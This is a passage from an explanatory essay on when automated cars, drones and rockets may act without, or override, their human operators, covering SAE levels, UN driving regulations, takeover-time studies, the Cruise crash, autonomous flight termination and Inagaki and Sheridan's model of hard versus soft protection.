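| 1. Driver assistance | driver, with help on either steering or speed | driver | system disengages immediately |
| 2. Partial automation | system steers and controls speed; driver watches the road | driver | system disengages immediately |
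| 3. Conditional automation | system, within its design limits | a user who has to stay ready | system disengages immediately |
| 4. High automation | system, within its design limits | system | system may delay |
| 5. Full automation | system, wherever a typical driver could manage | system | system may delay |

A Level 3 user can stop watching the road but has to respond to a request to take over. At Level 4 the user can ignore the request, because the system will bring the car to a safer state by itself.

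SAE levels, unlike EASA's fixed ranks, depend on which feature is engaged, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a country road and Level 4 in a car park. The manufacturer assigns each feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do, and no test can confirm the level.

An SAE level also describes the role a person is supposed to play, even if they are not playing it. In an example from J3016, a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep in the driver's seat still counts as the "fallback-ready user". The level therefore does not show whether the override is effective.

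### When the car may delay a handover

A Level 3 system has to yield control to its user immediately because the user is the backup for faults that the system may not be monitoring. J3016 mentions a broken suspension component, for example. The user might feel the car pulling to one side while the software continues as normal.

At Levels 4 and 5, the system may delay a handover to make it smoother or to avoid creating a hazard. J3016 gives two examples. A car in a tight curve may release the steering gradually, as the user's steering shows that he or she is fully engaged in driving again. A car in a high-speed convoy may keep control until it has left the convoy, since a human may not be able to safely maintain the small gap between cars.

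Suppose a car in the convoy is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, 10 metres behind another car. If the car in front brakes hard and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, the follower needs 30 metres more road to stop but has only 10. Almost any driver who took over at that speed and distance would be relying on the car in front not to brake.

During the delay, the user cannot override the decision because the system ignores a working control. This is easier to justify than a permanent limit, since the user gets the car back within seconds or perhaps a minute. But J3016 sets no maximum delay, and as a set of definitions it imposes no requirements. The argument about the broken suspension also applies at Level 4. A Level 4 system is supposed to handle failures itself, but if it misses one, a passenger who feels the car shaking has just as good a reason to want it to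 stop.

### From a missing response to a standstill

*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), turns some of these ideas into binding rules. UNECE hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle standards. The regulation covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that the function drives in place of the driver on motorway-type roads. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited its use to traffic jams. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres.

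The car must keep checking that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the controls. If the system has not detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning. If the driver does not respond suitably within 15 seconds of the warning, the system issues a transition demand, which is a request to take over. It also issues one if the driver leaves the seat or unfastens the seat belt.

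The system also issues a transition demand when it is approaching the end of its design limits, for example at a motorway exit. It must do so early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver never responds. UNECE requires built-in displays to suspend other activities, such as playing a film, as soon as the demand begins. The demand must become more insistent within four seconds.

If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, and is meant to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. This is roughly half of a car's maximum braking on a dry road, and gives the traffic behind more time to react. The car may brake harder for a moment to jolt the driver awake, or when a severe failure makes it necessary.

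The table shows what could happen if a driver fainted at 130 km/h, the system took the longest time allowed to detect this, and the manoeuvre began as early as the rule normally permits.

| Time after fainting | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | begins to warn the driver | 1.1 km |
| 45 seconds | issues a transition demand | 1.6 km |
| 55 seconds | begins to brake | 2.0 km |
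| 64 seconds | stands still | 2.1 km |

A camera that detected closed eyes would usually shorten the first step. Even a minute is short compared with the 20 minutes that Autoland can wait on a King Air, and the car keeps its lane and its distance throughout. The most dangerous period probably begins once the car has stopped.

If a Level 3 request goes unanswered and the car stops in its lane, J3016 classes the stop as a "failure mitigation strategy", something the vehicle does after the planned fallback has already failed, rather than a minimal risk condition. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) makes a good case that this distinction matters. A human driver who has a heart attack can be excused for stopping in a live lane because nobody can redesign humans. Engineers do design automated driving systems, so a stop in a live lane is still a failure, even if it is an acceptable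 one. Calling it "minimal risk" makes it easy to forget that a better design might have reached the hard shoulder.

China's rules for Level 3 go further than J3016. Its mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, requires a Level 3 system to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over, and to be able to change lanes while doing so, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

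### Steering against the system

A driver can end automated lane keeping with a switch, or by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The system ignores light touches, so a knee against the wheel does not return control to a driver who is reading. Braking harder than the system overrides its speed control. Pressing either pedal firmly also triggers a transition demand.

A driver can override the system by steering with enough force for long enough. The threshold depends on whether the driver seems attentive, which the car judges mainly from where the driver is looking. Someone watching the road can take over with a lighter touch than someone looking at a phone. This is a soft protection, like those on a Boeing 777, except that its strength varies with how attentive the driver seems.

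Once the car has issued a demand or begun its manoeuvre, the driver can also end the automation just by taking hold of the wheel, as long as the system confirms that the driver is attentive. Autoland has no such check. The car's check offers some protection against a driver who wakes up and grabs the wheel without knowing what is going on. It does not test whether the driver understands the situation, so a dazed person staring straight ahead could pass it.

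The regulation also lets the system reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input on any of the controls if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. For example, if a driver looks up from a book, sees brake lights and swerves towards a lorry in the next lane, the system can hold the wheel against the swerve. The system may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of a collision has passed.

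So a Level 3 car may briefly do what J3016 describes only for Levels 4 and 5. The rule is sensible if the lorry is real. But if a faulty sensor has falsely detected the lorry and the driver is swerving to avoid a real child, the rule could kill someone. A false stall warning caused a similar failure on Qantas 72, pushing the plane's nose down. The regulation limits this danger by letting the system suppress the driver's input only when a collision is imminent, but a false reading can also indicate an imminent collision.

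### How fast drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments in which an automated car, usually a simulated one, asked a driver to take over. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds to respond on average, though the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet or looking away from the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a light.

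Ten seconds may be less generous than these figures suggest, because many of the experiments staged an emergency a few seconds ahead, which makes people hurry, and the participants knew they were in a study of automated driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control on a motorway when nothing was wrong. They took from about 2 to 26 seconds, and typically longer if they had been reading. A car with a ten-second limit would therefore begin to brake while some healthy drivers were still preparing to take over.

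For most purposes the slowest drivers matter more than the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 cars each issue two transition demands a day and that drivers miss one in 1,000. Then 200 cars a day would stop on motorways, most of them with a conscious driver. Giving drivers longer to respond would reduce that number but leave incapacitated drivers on the road for longer. A better alert would help more, because it would reduce the number without that delay.

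Response time is also an incomplete measure, because a driver can grab the wheel within two seconds but take much longer to work out where the other cars are. Onnasch and colleagues would predict this difficulty, since the system has been choosing every action.

These experiments provide very little evidence about drivers who cannot respond at all, because researchers cannot ethically make a volunteer lose consciousness while driving. Engineers can test on a closed track whether a car stops when a test driver pretends to be unconscious. They need data from ordinary traffic to find out whether the car recognises real strokes and seizures, and how often it stops when the driver is well, but far less of this data seems to be public than simulator data.

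### Emergency stops in ordinary cars

Most cars on the road have no Level 3 function, but many can steer along a lane while the driver supervises. The UN regulation on such assistance, published by EUR-Lex, stresses that it never replaces the driver. This leaves open what the car should do if the driver passes out. The car would respect the driver's authority most fully if it stopped steering, but that would also be the most dangerous option.

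UN Regulation 79, which governs steering equipment, now provides for a risk mitigation function. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021) describes it as an automated emergency response to a driver who is incapacitated or unresponsive while using automated steering. The rule partly addressed a problem raised by the carmakers' association, OICA, which pointed out that safety systems regulators had approved in the past could no longer get approval under a newer version of the regulation. Governments adopted the change by seven votes to none, with 27 abstentions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

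GlobalAutoRegs' *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)* provisionally describes the function as steering for a limited time, with the aim of bringing the vehicle to a safe stop within a target area. Volkswagen's Emergency Assist is a typical example. If the driver stops steering, braking and accelerating, the car gives warnings and then brakes in short jolts. If the driver still does not respond, the car switches on the hazard lights, keeps to its lane and slows to a stop. The driver can cancel at any time by steering, braking or pressing the accelerator.

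Like Autoland, such a car infers incapacitation from a lack of response. The inference is stronger in a car because a driver supervising it should touch the wheel every few seconds, whereas a pilot in cruise may have nothing to do for a long time. A mistake also does less harm, because an alert driver can cancel the stop by nudging the wheel.

An unconscious driver is unlikely to press a button like Autoland's, but may well slump onto the wheel or, during a seizure, push hard on the accelerator. A car that cancels its intervention after any input would then return control to someone who cannot drive. Requiring a deliberate pattern of input, or checking the driver's eyes as lane keeping systems do, would reduce this risk but make the override slower for a driver who is well.

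Manufacturers have considerable freedom to decide when the emergency response begins, which makes their systems hard to test. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) records that in November 2025 France proposed requiring manufacturers to supply an objective way to determine when the function starts. Without knowing that moment, an inspector cannot tell whether the warnings came early enough.

### Driverless taxis

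A driverless taxi has no driver to wake up. The people who might intervene are a passenger, who may be a child or drunk, and a company employee, who may be in another city.

J3016 does not assign the fallback to passengers. In a vehicle with no controls for a driver, they may be able to demand a stop, for instance by pulling an emergency lever. The system would then either reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the shoulder, or stop in its path. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, gives passengers a button to request that the car pull over, but the car selects the place. This is reasonable in city traffic, where an instant stop might leave the passenger on a level crossing, but less reassuring if the passenger wants to stop because the car is driving badly.

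A remote driver steers and brakes the car from a distance, while a remote assistant only gives it information or advice, for example that a lane is closed or that a certain path around a parked van is clear. Waymo said in 2024 that its remote staff are assistants, and that the car stays in charge of the driving and does not rely on their input alone. This protects the car from a mistaken instruction or a bad phone connection, but it also means that a remote assistant cannot override the car.

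A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how little either group may be able to do. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as an impact on the side of the car and responded as planned by pulling over out of traffic, dragging the woman, who was under the car, about 20 feet.

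The taxi had no passengers, and it moved again so soon after first stopping that remote staff had no realistic chance to prevent it. Bystanders could not stop it either. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported on the crash for Cruise in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

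Pulling over is usually the safer choice after a minor collision, but here it made a terrible accident worse. Perception errors were partly to blame, and so was the designers' decision to let the car move after a crash without anyone's approval. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay put in similar cases. Moving a stationary car after a collision can wait, and requiring a person to approve it blocks a lane for a few minutes, which is minor compared with the harm it can prevent.

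Systems that wait for human confirmation can stall when many requests arrive at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting at junctions added to the jams. The supervisor with twelve drones in a thunderstorm faces the same problem, though a stationary car can wait more safely than a drone in the air.

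### The new UN rules

Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for automated driving in general, including vehicles with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties.

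The first text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It was still pending in early December 2026. The UN notified governments of the draft on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027.

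The other text is a global technical regulation, which has no force in a country until that country adopts it into national law. The United States belongs to the treaty that covers such regulations. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, explains that each party is expected to begin the adoption process but may decline to adopt the text if it gives its reasons in writing.

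Both texts distinguish features that need a fallback user from features that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle security company, a system that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must reach what the rules call a "mitigated risk condition" by itself. The word "mitigated" is more accurate than "minimal", and it partly answers the Stanford objection.

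The readiness check extends the approach of Regulation 157 to all automated driving. The car determines whether a person is fit to take over, which is the reverse of human oversight as the AI Act describes it. This seems right for a handover that the car has requested, since a failed check only makes the car stop. It would be more troubling if a failed check could prevent a driver who had noticed a fault from taking over.

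The details are still unsettled. In April 2026, SAE objected to draft guidance which implied that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard when they stop. It proposed requiring features both with and without a fallback user to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Governments were still revising the guidance in September. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond* reports that the working group behind the rules has also listed remote assistance and the process for deactivating a system, the two main ways a person could override a driverless car, among the subjects that need more work.

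The rules also rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring after sale and the manufacturer's own safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. Japan's representative explained this in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The approach suits a technology that no fixed set of tests could cover, but it depends heavily on whoever checks the argument. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that without independent assessment a safety case could become a paper exercise. It also asked that every incident report state whether the system had requested a takeover, whether it had begun a move to a minimal risk condition, and whether remote staff were assisting or driving. It wanted the miles driven as well, which are needed to turn a count of failed takeovers into a rate.

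## Drones without a link and rockets that destroy themselves

A driverless taxi that cannot reach its remote staff can stop and wait. A drone can hover only until its battery runs down, and a rocket on its way to orbit can't wait at all. Both may have to continue without human help, even when the people responsible are healthy, trained and paying attention. A drone's operator loses control when the radio link fails. On many modern rockets, engineers have deliberately removed the launch team's control over whether the rocket destroys itself.

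### What a drone does when its link fails

EASA gives a lost link as an example of what might separate Level 3B from Level 3A. Most drones have a simple plan for a lost link that doesn't need AI. Typically the drone first hovers or circles, because many interruptions last only a few seconds. If the link stays down, it climbs to a set height, flies back to its starting point and lands. If the battery won't last that long, it lands where it is. Some drones can also end the flight at once by stopping their motors and opening a parachute.

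People choose this plan before takeoff. The manufacturer determines the available steps, and the operator usually sets the return height and landing point. In flight, the drone only has to measure things such as the time since the last signal and the remaining battery charge, and it doesn't judge whether returning is a good idea.

The plan can therefore go wrong if something changes after takeoff. Suppose an operator inspecting a building site sets a return height of 40 metres, and a crane then swings its arm across the route at that height. If the link is lost, the operator can't steer the drone around the crane, and the drone flies into it while following the plan.

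A drone could instead make some of these decisions itself. EASA expects machine learning to help drones in emergencies by detecting obstacles such as cranes and checking planned landing sites for people. Such a drone could reject the planned site and pick another. But nobody would have approved the new site, and the drone could mistake a crowded beach for an empty one. A sensible compromise would be for the operator to approve several sites before the flight and let the drone choose among them.

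Regulators now examine lost-link plans in advance. Under Part 108, the FAA's framework for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, lost-link behaviour is a design requirement instead of an emergency procedure, according to Commercial UAV News. In Europe, the risk assessment method in EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) has a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. If a drone hypothetically lost its link once every 100 hours, meeting that target would require fewer than one death per 10,000 lost links, even if the drone caused no deaths in any other way.

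### A healthy rocket and a missing signal

A preset response to lost contact can also destroy a working vehicle. On 25 May 2017 the American and New Zealand company Rocket Lab launched its first Electron rocket from New Zealand's Mahia Peninsula. Four minutes later, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, ground equipment temporarily lost contact with the rocket. Safety officials followed standard procedure and ended the flight. Electron's termination system shuts down the engines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017).

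The rocket had been on course for orbit. Rocket Lab's review, which SpaceNews published and the FAA oversaw, traced the problem to a device that turned radio signals into position data for the safety officials. A contractor had not switched on the device's error correction, so much of the data came out corrupted. Peter Beck, the company's chief executive, blamed "an incorrect tick box". Rocket Lab's own receivers did not have the problem, and it disappeared when engineers replayed the recorded signals through correctly configured equipment.

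The officials do not seem to have made a mistake. Without reliable position data, they could not tell whether the rocket was flying normally or heading for a town, and their procedure specified what to do in either case. People were in the loop, but whoever wrote the procedure had already made the important judgement.

### From a destruct button to an onboard computer

Rockets need a way to end a flight because a stray one can carry hundreds of tonnes of fuel into a populated area. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B drifted off course and crashed near a village. Jonathan O'Callaghan reported in Aerospace America in 2023 that the Chinese government counted six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds.

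In the United States, a safety officer traditionally decided whether to destroy a rocket in flight. Phipps, in *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration*, describes how the officer compared the rocket's position with its planned path and with protected zones. If the rocket broke the rules, the officer sent a destruct command that dispersed its propellants, so that it lost thrust and the debris fell in a controlled area. An autonomous flight termination system does the same job with a box on the rocket. The table draws mainly on NASA's 2019 slides, *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)*.

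| | Safety officer | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Source of position data | ground radar and data radioed from the rocket | satellite navigation and motion sensors on the rocket |
| Comparison with the limits | officer watches a display | redundant processors apply stored rules |
| Path of the command | radio, from a transmitter on the ground | electrical signal inside the rocket |
| Time to decide | about 3 to 5 seconds | milliseconds |
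| Radio contact fails | officer may lose both the data and the means to act | system continues as before |

Before each launch, safety analysts write the rules that the box will apply. A typical rule concerns the point where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped now. If that point crosses a line on the map that protects a town, the box ends the flight. eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, the online text of the US launch rules, requires a flight safety system to abort a flight in three situations:

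- valid data show that the rocket has crossed a safety limit
- the rocket is approaching conditions that could disable the safety system, and might later cross a limit
- the tracking data are invalid, and the rocket might cross a limit

The provision on invalid data resembles the procedure that ended Rocket Lab's flight, but it allows a rocket to keep flying if the rocket could not cross a limit. An onboard system also avoids the fault that Rocket Lab had, because the position data do not have to travel by radio. Rocket Lab switched to a fully autonomous system in December 2019, according to SatNews' *A First for Rocket Lab with their Recent Running Out Of Fingers* (2019).

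A good range safety officer could react within seconds. In August 1998 a Titan IV lost control about 40 seconds after liftoff from Florida, and the destruct command followed at 45 seconds. But Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* puts the time for interpreting the data at only 2.5 seconds, because sending the command also takes time. It notes that a hasty mistake could destroy a healthy rocket.

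The delay matters even if the officer never makes a mistake. A rocket travelling at 2 kilometres a second covers 6 to 10 kilometres during a delay of three to five seconds. The analysts therefore have to move the limit further from the town, so the officer has to destroy some rockets that might have recovered. NASA lists the extra room that rockets get under the autonomous system among its advantages.

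Money was at least as strong a motive as safety. Herman explains in *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* that the Air Force ran its Florida launch range with ageing equipment and fewer staff while more companies wanted to launch. A retired Air Force colonel told O'Callaghan that preparing the ground equipment for a different rocket often took 72 hours. An onboard system can also keep working when the rocket is beyond the horizon and out of view of ground stations, and can track several boosters at once as they fly back to land.

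### How independent are the processors?

On the autonomous system's first test flight, in New Mexico in April 2006, engineers used two satellite navigation sensors and two independently programmed processors, each with its own set of rules, according to NASA. Later designs also duplicate sensors and processors so that no single fault can disable the system.

Duplicate processors offer little protection against a mistake in the rules or in software that they all share. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) reports that by 2024 the US Space Force had approved only one autonomous flight termination system, whose core software several types of rocket used or planned to use. Sharing the software makes it worth checking very thoroughly, but a flaw that survives the checks could affect all of those rockets, like the weakness shared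 by the Lufthansa A321's vanes.

For the most dangerous launches, eCFR requires a design reliability of 99.9%, at 95% confidence. Proving this with trials alone would take about 3,000 in a row without a failure, so a company has to rely largely on analysis and on tests of individual parts. The same requirement applies separately to any part of the system on the ground. Two parts that each just met it would both work 99.8% of the time, so removing the ground part can halve the allowed failure rate.

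### Nobody on the ground can stop it

NASA's equipment list for the traditional system includes a command receiver on the rocket and transmitters on the ground. The list for the autonomous system includes neither, so people on the ground apparently cannot override it, either to prevent the rocket's destruction or to order it. The rocket still sends radio data, but only to keep people informed and to help investigators afterwards.

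A company could in principle add a receiver for human commands. Astos Solutions' *Executive Summary Report*, from a European Space Agency study, defines an autonomous system as one that can destroy the launcher "without human intervention", which doesn't rule out a human command as well. A cancel button would be nearly useless, because the charges fire within milliseconds of the decision. It would be more useful to let a person order the destruction if the box failed, but the range would then have to keep the transmitters and trained officers it wanted to do without.

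### Falcon 9 and Starship

The autonomous system first had the power to destroy a rocket in flight on 19 February 2017, when a SpaceX Falcon 9 carried cargo towards the International Space Station. Earlier versions had flown without that power, which let safety staff compare the system's decisions with what had happened. Wayne Monteith, the Air Force commander who oversaw the launch, told O'Callaghan that it was very tense: "If there had been an anomaly, I was the one who approved it." Monteith accepted responsibility before liftoff, whereas EASA has yet to settle who is accountable at Level 3.

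The flight went well and the first stage landed safely. This was evidence that the system would not destroy a healthy rocket, but the flight did not test whether the system would destroy one that went off course.

According to Foust, in *Starship after the dust settles*, SpaceX's Starship lost its steering 85 seconds after liftoff from Texas on 20 April 2023 and later began to tumble. Foust writes that controllers sent the destruct command, but a letter from the FAA (2023) to SpaceX attributes it to the autonomous system. SpaceX said all the detonators fired as expected, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the rocket needed a longer detonation cord, the explosive that tears open the tanks, and that thicker air at lower altitude had probably helped break it up.

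The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico and hurt nobody, but a 40-second delay close to the launch site could have been a disaster. The system's decision seems to have been correct, and the failure was in carrying it out. A safety officer firing the same charges by hand would have got the same result. Duplicate detonators would not have helped either if the designers had misjudged how much explosive the rocket needed.

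SpaceX's investigation produced 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. The FAA accepted them and required SpaceX to complete those that affected public safety before Starship flew again. OPB's *A 'successful failure'* (2023) reports that SpaceX fitted larger charges. On the second flight, in November 2023, the system destroyed the upper stage after its engines shut down. MyRGV quotes the FAA as saying that the system acted "per flight safety rules".

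The wider rules have since moved further towards automation. Mobility Engineering reported that rockets launching from federal ranges would have to carry an autonomous unit from 2025. In May 2025, the FAA published draft guidance on designing and testing flight safety systems. According to the Federal Register (2025), however, this guidance concerns launches where a failure would endanger fewer people, to which the 99.9% requirement does not apply.

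### Judgement before liftoff

The range's chief engineer told Herman that his team still writes the safety rules, and that the automated system "shifts the workload to the front-end of the launch process". On launch day, people check that the box contains the right rules, that the area is clear and that the weather is acceptable. They can hold the countdown until the rocket leaves the pad.

Deciding early helps because some of these choices are hard to make well in three seconds. The Long March that crashed in 1996 had a termination system, but a retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. Analysts with weeks to work can determine whether falling debris or an intact rocket would endanger more people. eCFR requires them to design limits that don't increase the danger to the public. It also caps expected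 casualties at one per 10,000 launches and requires an independent team to test safety-critical software. The company must submit its limits with its application, so a regulator can examine each one before anyone depends on it.

Fixed rules can still be too strict or too lenient. In January 2018 a European Ariane 5 flew off course and passed over the town of Kourou in French Guiana, yet its two satellites reached orbit. A stricter limit might have destroyed a rocket that could still complete its mission. The mission's success doesn't prove that letting the rocket fly was right, though, because the people of Kourou bore an unplanned risk.

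Rockets suit this approach because the test is simple. The box compares the rocket's position and speed with limits that people have already approved, and it doesn't have to recognise anything. A drone looking for a safe place to land also has no passengers, but it has to tell people from bushes, and it often has a minute or more in which an operator could help if the link came back. Its software is much harder to approve in advance than a rocket's limits, because nobody can list every scene its camera might see.

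The absence of a crew matters just as much, because an unnecessary destruction loses only a rocket and its cargo, while a missed one could kill people on the ground. Designers of uncrewed systems therefore prefer to err toward destruction, and for many serious internal errors, a single fault is enough to trigger it. NASA does not allow a single fault to destroy a rocket with astronauts aboard. Designers of crewed rockets also have to consider delaying the destruction so that the crew can escape, and giving people a way to override it.

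## When a machine may overrule its operator

Designers of cars and aircraft have to decide separately whether a machine may act without anyone's consent and whether it may carry on when somebody tries to stop it, because a driver or an airline pilot may disagree with the machine and be right. When a computer destroys an uncrewed rocket, there is nobody aboard to disagree.

### Acting without consent and refusing an override

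Garmin's Autoland acts without consent, but a pilot can cancel it. Airbus's flight limits refuse an override.

Incapacitation is a good reason to let a machine act without the pilot's consent, because an unconscious pilot cannot give it. It is a much weaker reason to refuse an override, since an unconscious pilot won't attempt one. Removing Autoland's cancel button would matter only if someone would otherwise have pressed it, so the argument for removing it depends on who that person is likely to be.

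| Who tries to override | If the machine yields | If the machine refuses |
|---|---|---|
| a pilot who has recovered, or was never ill | a competent person takes over | a competent person is stuck with a system that may be less reliable |
| a pilot who is short of oxygen but feels fine | the aircraft may crash | the system can still land it |
| a driver slumped on the wheel | the car follows an accidental input | the car stops in its lane |
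| a frightened passenger | an untrained person has the controls | the system continues |
| a pilot who wants to crash | everyone on board may die | the system may save them |

In every row, the machine may also be wrong about the danger, for example because of a faulty sensor. Refusing the operator's command then makes things worse, whoever the operator is.

A machine can rarely tell these people apart. Requiring a deliberate input would rule out the slumped driver, but not a pilot short of oxygen, who can still press a button deliberately. The aircraft could require the pilot to type in a number from the screen, which would detect some confused pilots. A healthy pilot could spare the few seconds this takes in a quiet cruise, but in a sudden dive the delay might be fatal.

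### A model of braking and changing lanes

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Many engineers have held a similar principle, human-centred automation, under which the human must always have final authority. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) used probability theory to argue that this principle cannot hold in every situation.

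They start with a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply. A computer could warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. The probability that a warning prevents the accident is:

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

U means that the traffic situation is unsafe, and NA means that the driver is taking no action. Quotation marks indicate the computer's judgement, which may be wrong. P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer judges the situation unsafe when it is, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it correctly detects the driver's inaction. P(IA|warning) is the probability that the driver initiates an action, here braking, in response to the warning.

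Automatic braking removes the last term, so it prevents at least as many accidents as a warning. If the driver is unconscious, P(IA|warning) is zero and the warning is useless. This is the simplest form of the argument from incapacitation, and it supports only acting without consent.

Inagaki and Sheridan's other case is a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind. Here A means that the driver is making the lane change, and BO that the driver breaks it off. The computer can warn, stiffen the steering wheel (soft protection) or block the steering (hard protection). The probabilities of preventing the accident are:

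- **Warning:** P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)
- **Soft protection:** P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)
- **Hard protection:** P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Hard protection performs best because it does not depend on the driver complying. But the computer may also intervene when the lane change is safe (S), with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S) in all three designs. The consequences differ because a driver can ignore a mistaken warning or push through a stiff wheel, but cannot override a hard protection.

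Inagaki and Sheridan compare these consequences without numbers, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose drivers start a million lane changes, of which 1,000 would end in a collision. The computer detects 90% of lane changes and recognises 90% of the dangerous ones. Drivers break off 60% of the time after a warning and 80% of the time when the wheel stiffens. A mistaken hard protection causes a collision one time in 100, because the driver was steering away from another danger. A mistaken soft protection does so one time in 1,000, and a mistaken warning never does.

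| | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 486 | 648 | 810 |
| Collisions caused if 1% of safe lane changes look unsafe | 0 | 9 | 90 |
| Net benefit at 1% | 486 | 639 | 720 |
| Collisions caused if 5% of safe lane changes look unsafe | 0 | 45 | 450 |
| Net benefit at 5% | 486 | 603 | 360 |

Changing P("U"|S), the chance that the computer judges a safe lane change unsafe, can reverse the ranking of the designs. Hard protection is the best design when this chance is 1% and the worst when it is 5%. It becomes worse than soft protection at about 2% and worse than a simple warning at about 3.6%. False alarms affect the ranking this much because there are 999 safe lane changes for every dangerous one.

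The crossover also depends on how readily drivers yield to the stiff wheel. If they always pushed through it, soft protection would prevent nothing, and hard protection would remain better until the system misjudged about 10% of safe lane changes as unsafe. Refusing an override is therefore most useful when the operator is determined to do the wrong thing or is slumped over the controls.

A computer can reduce false alarms by waiting until the last moment, as Auto GCAS does in the F-16. Waiting suits a machine that acts by itself, but it leaves a driver less time to respond to a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that one threshold could suit everyone, because drivers differ in skill and in the risks they accept. Their formulas assume that the computer's errors about the driver are independent of its errors about the traffic, but a single electrical fault could cause both.

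Better sensors would not prevent every mistaken refusal. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？*, imagines a full petrol tanker braking suddenly just ahead of a driver who is too close to stop. Swerving in front of a car in the next lane might then be less dangerous than hitting the tanker. A computer that blocked the swerve could kill the driver even if it had detected the approaching car correctly.

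### Soft and hard steering in a simulator

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, tested both cases with drivers in a moving-base simulator. Inagaki and Sheridan report that, in this experiment and a follow-up, automatic action prevented more accidents than warnings did because drivers sometimes disregarded the warnings. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but, despite this benefit, had reservations about a computer that blocked their lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do something they have failed to do, but dislike one that stops them from doing what they want.

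In *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, Itoh and Inagaki (2012) used a simulator to test three kinds of support for avoiding cars hidden in the driver's blind spot. These were a sound, a heavier steering wheel, and a hard protection that cancelled the driver's steering and controlled the angle of the tyres itself. The hard protection prevented more collisions than the other two, which were about equally effective.

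The weak result for soft protection is a reason to doubt that it is the natural compromise. In the worked example, if drivers broke off 60% of the time with either a warning or a stiff wheel, soft protection would be slightly worse than a warning whatever the rate of false alarms, because it would prevent the same number of collisions and cause a few more.

Drivers in the blind-spot test also accepted hard protection as readily as soft, which conflicts with the earlier finding. The results may differ because the car was hidden. A driver who could not see the danger may regard the intervention as help, while one who has checked the mirror and decided to go may regard it as interference. If so, acceptance depends partly on whether the driver can see afterwards that the intervention was justified.

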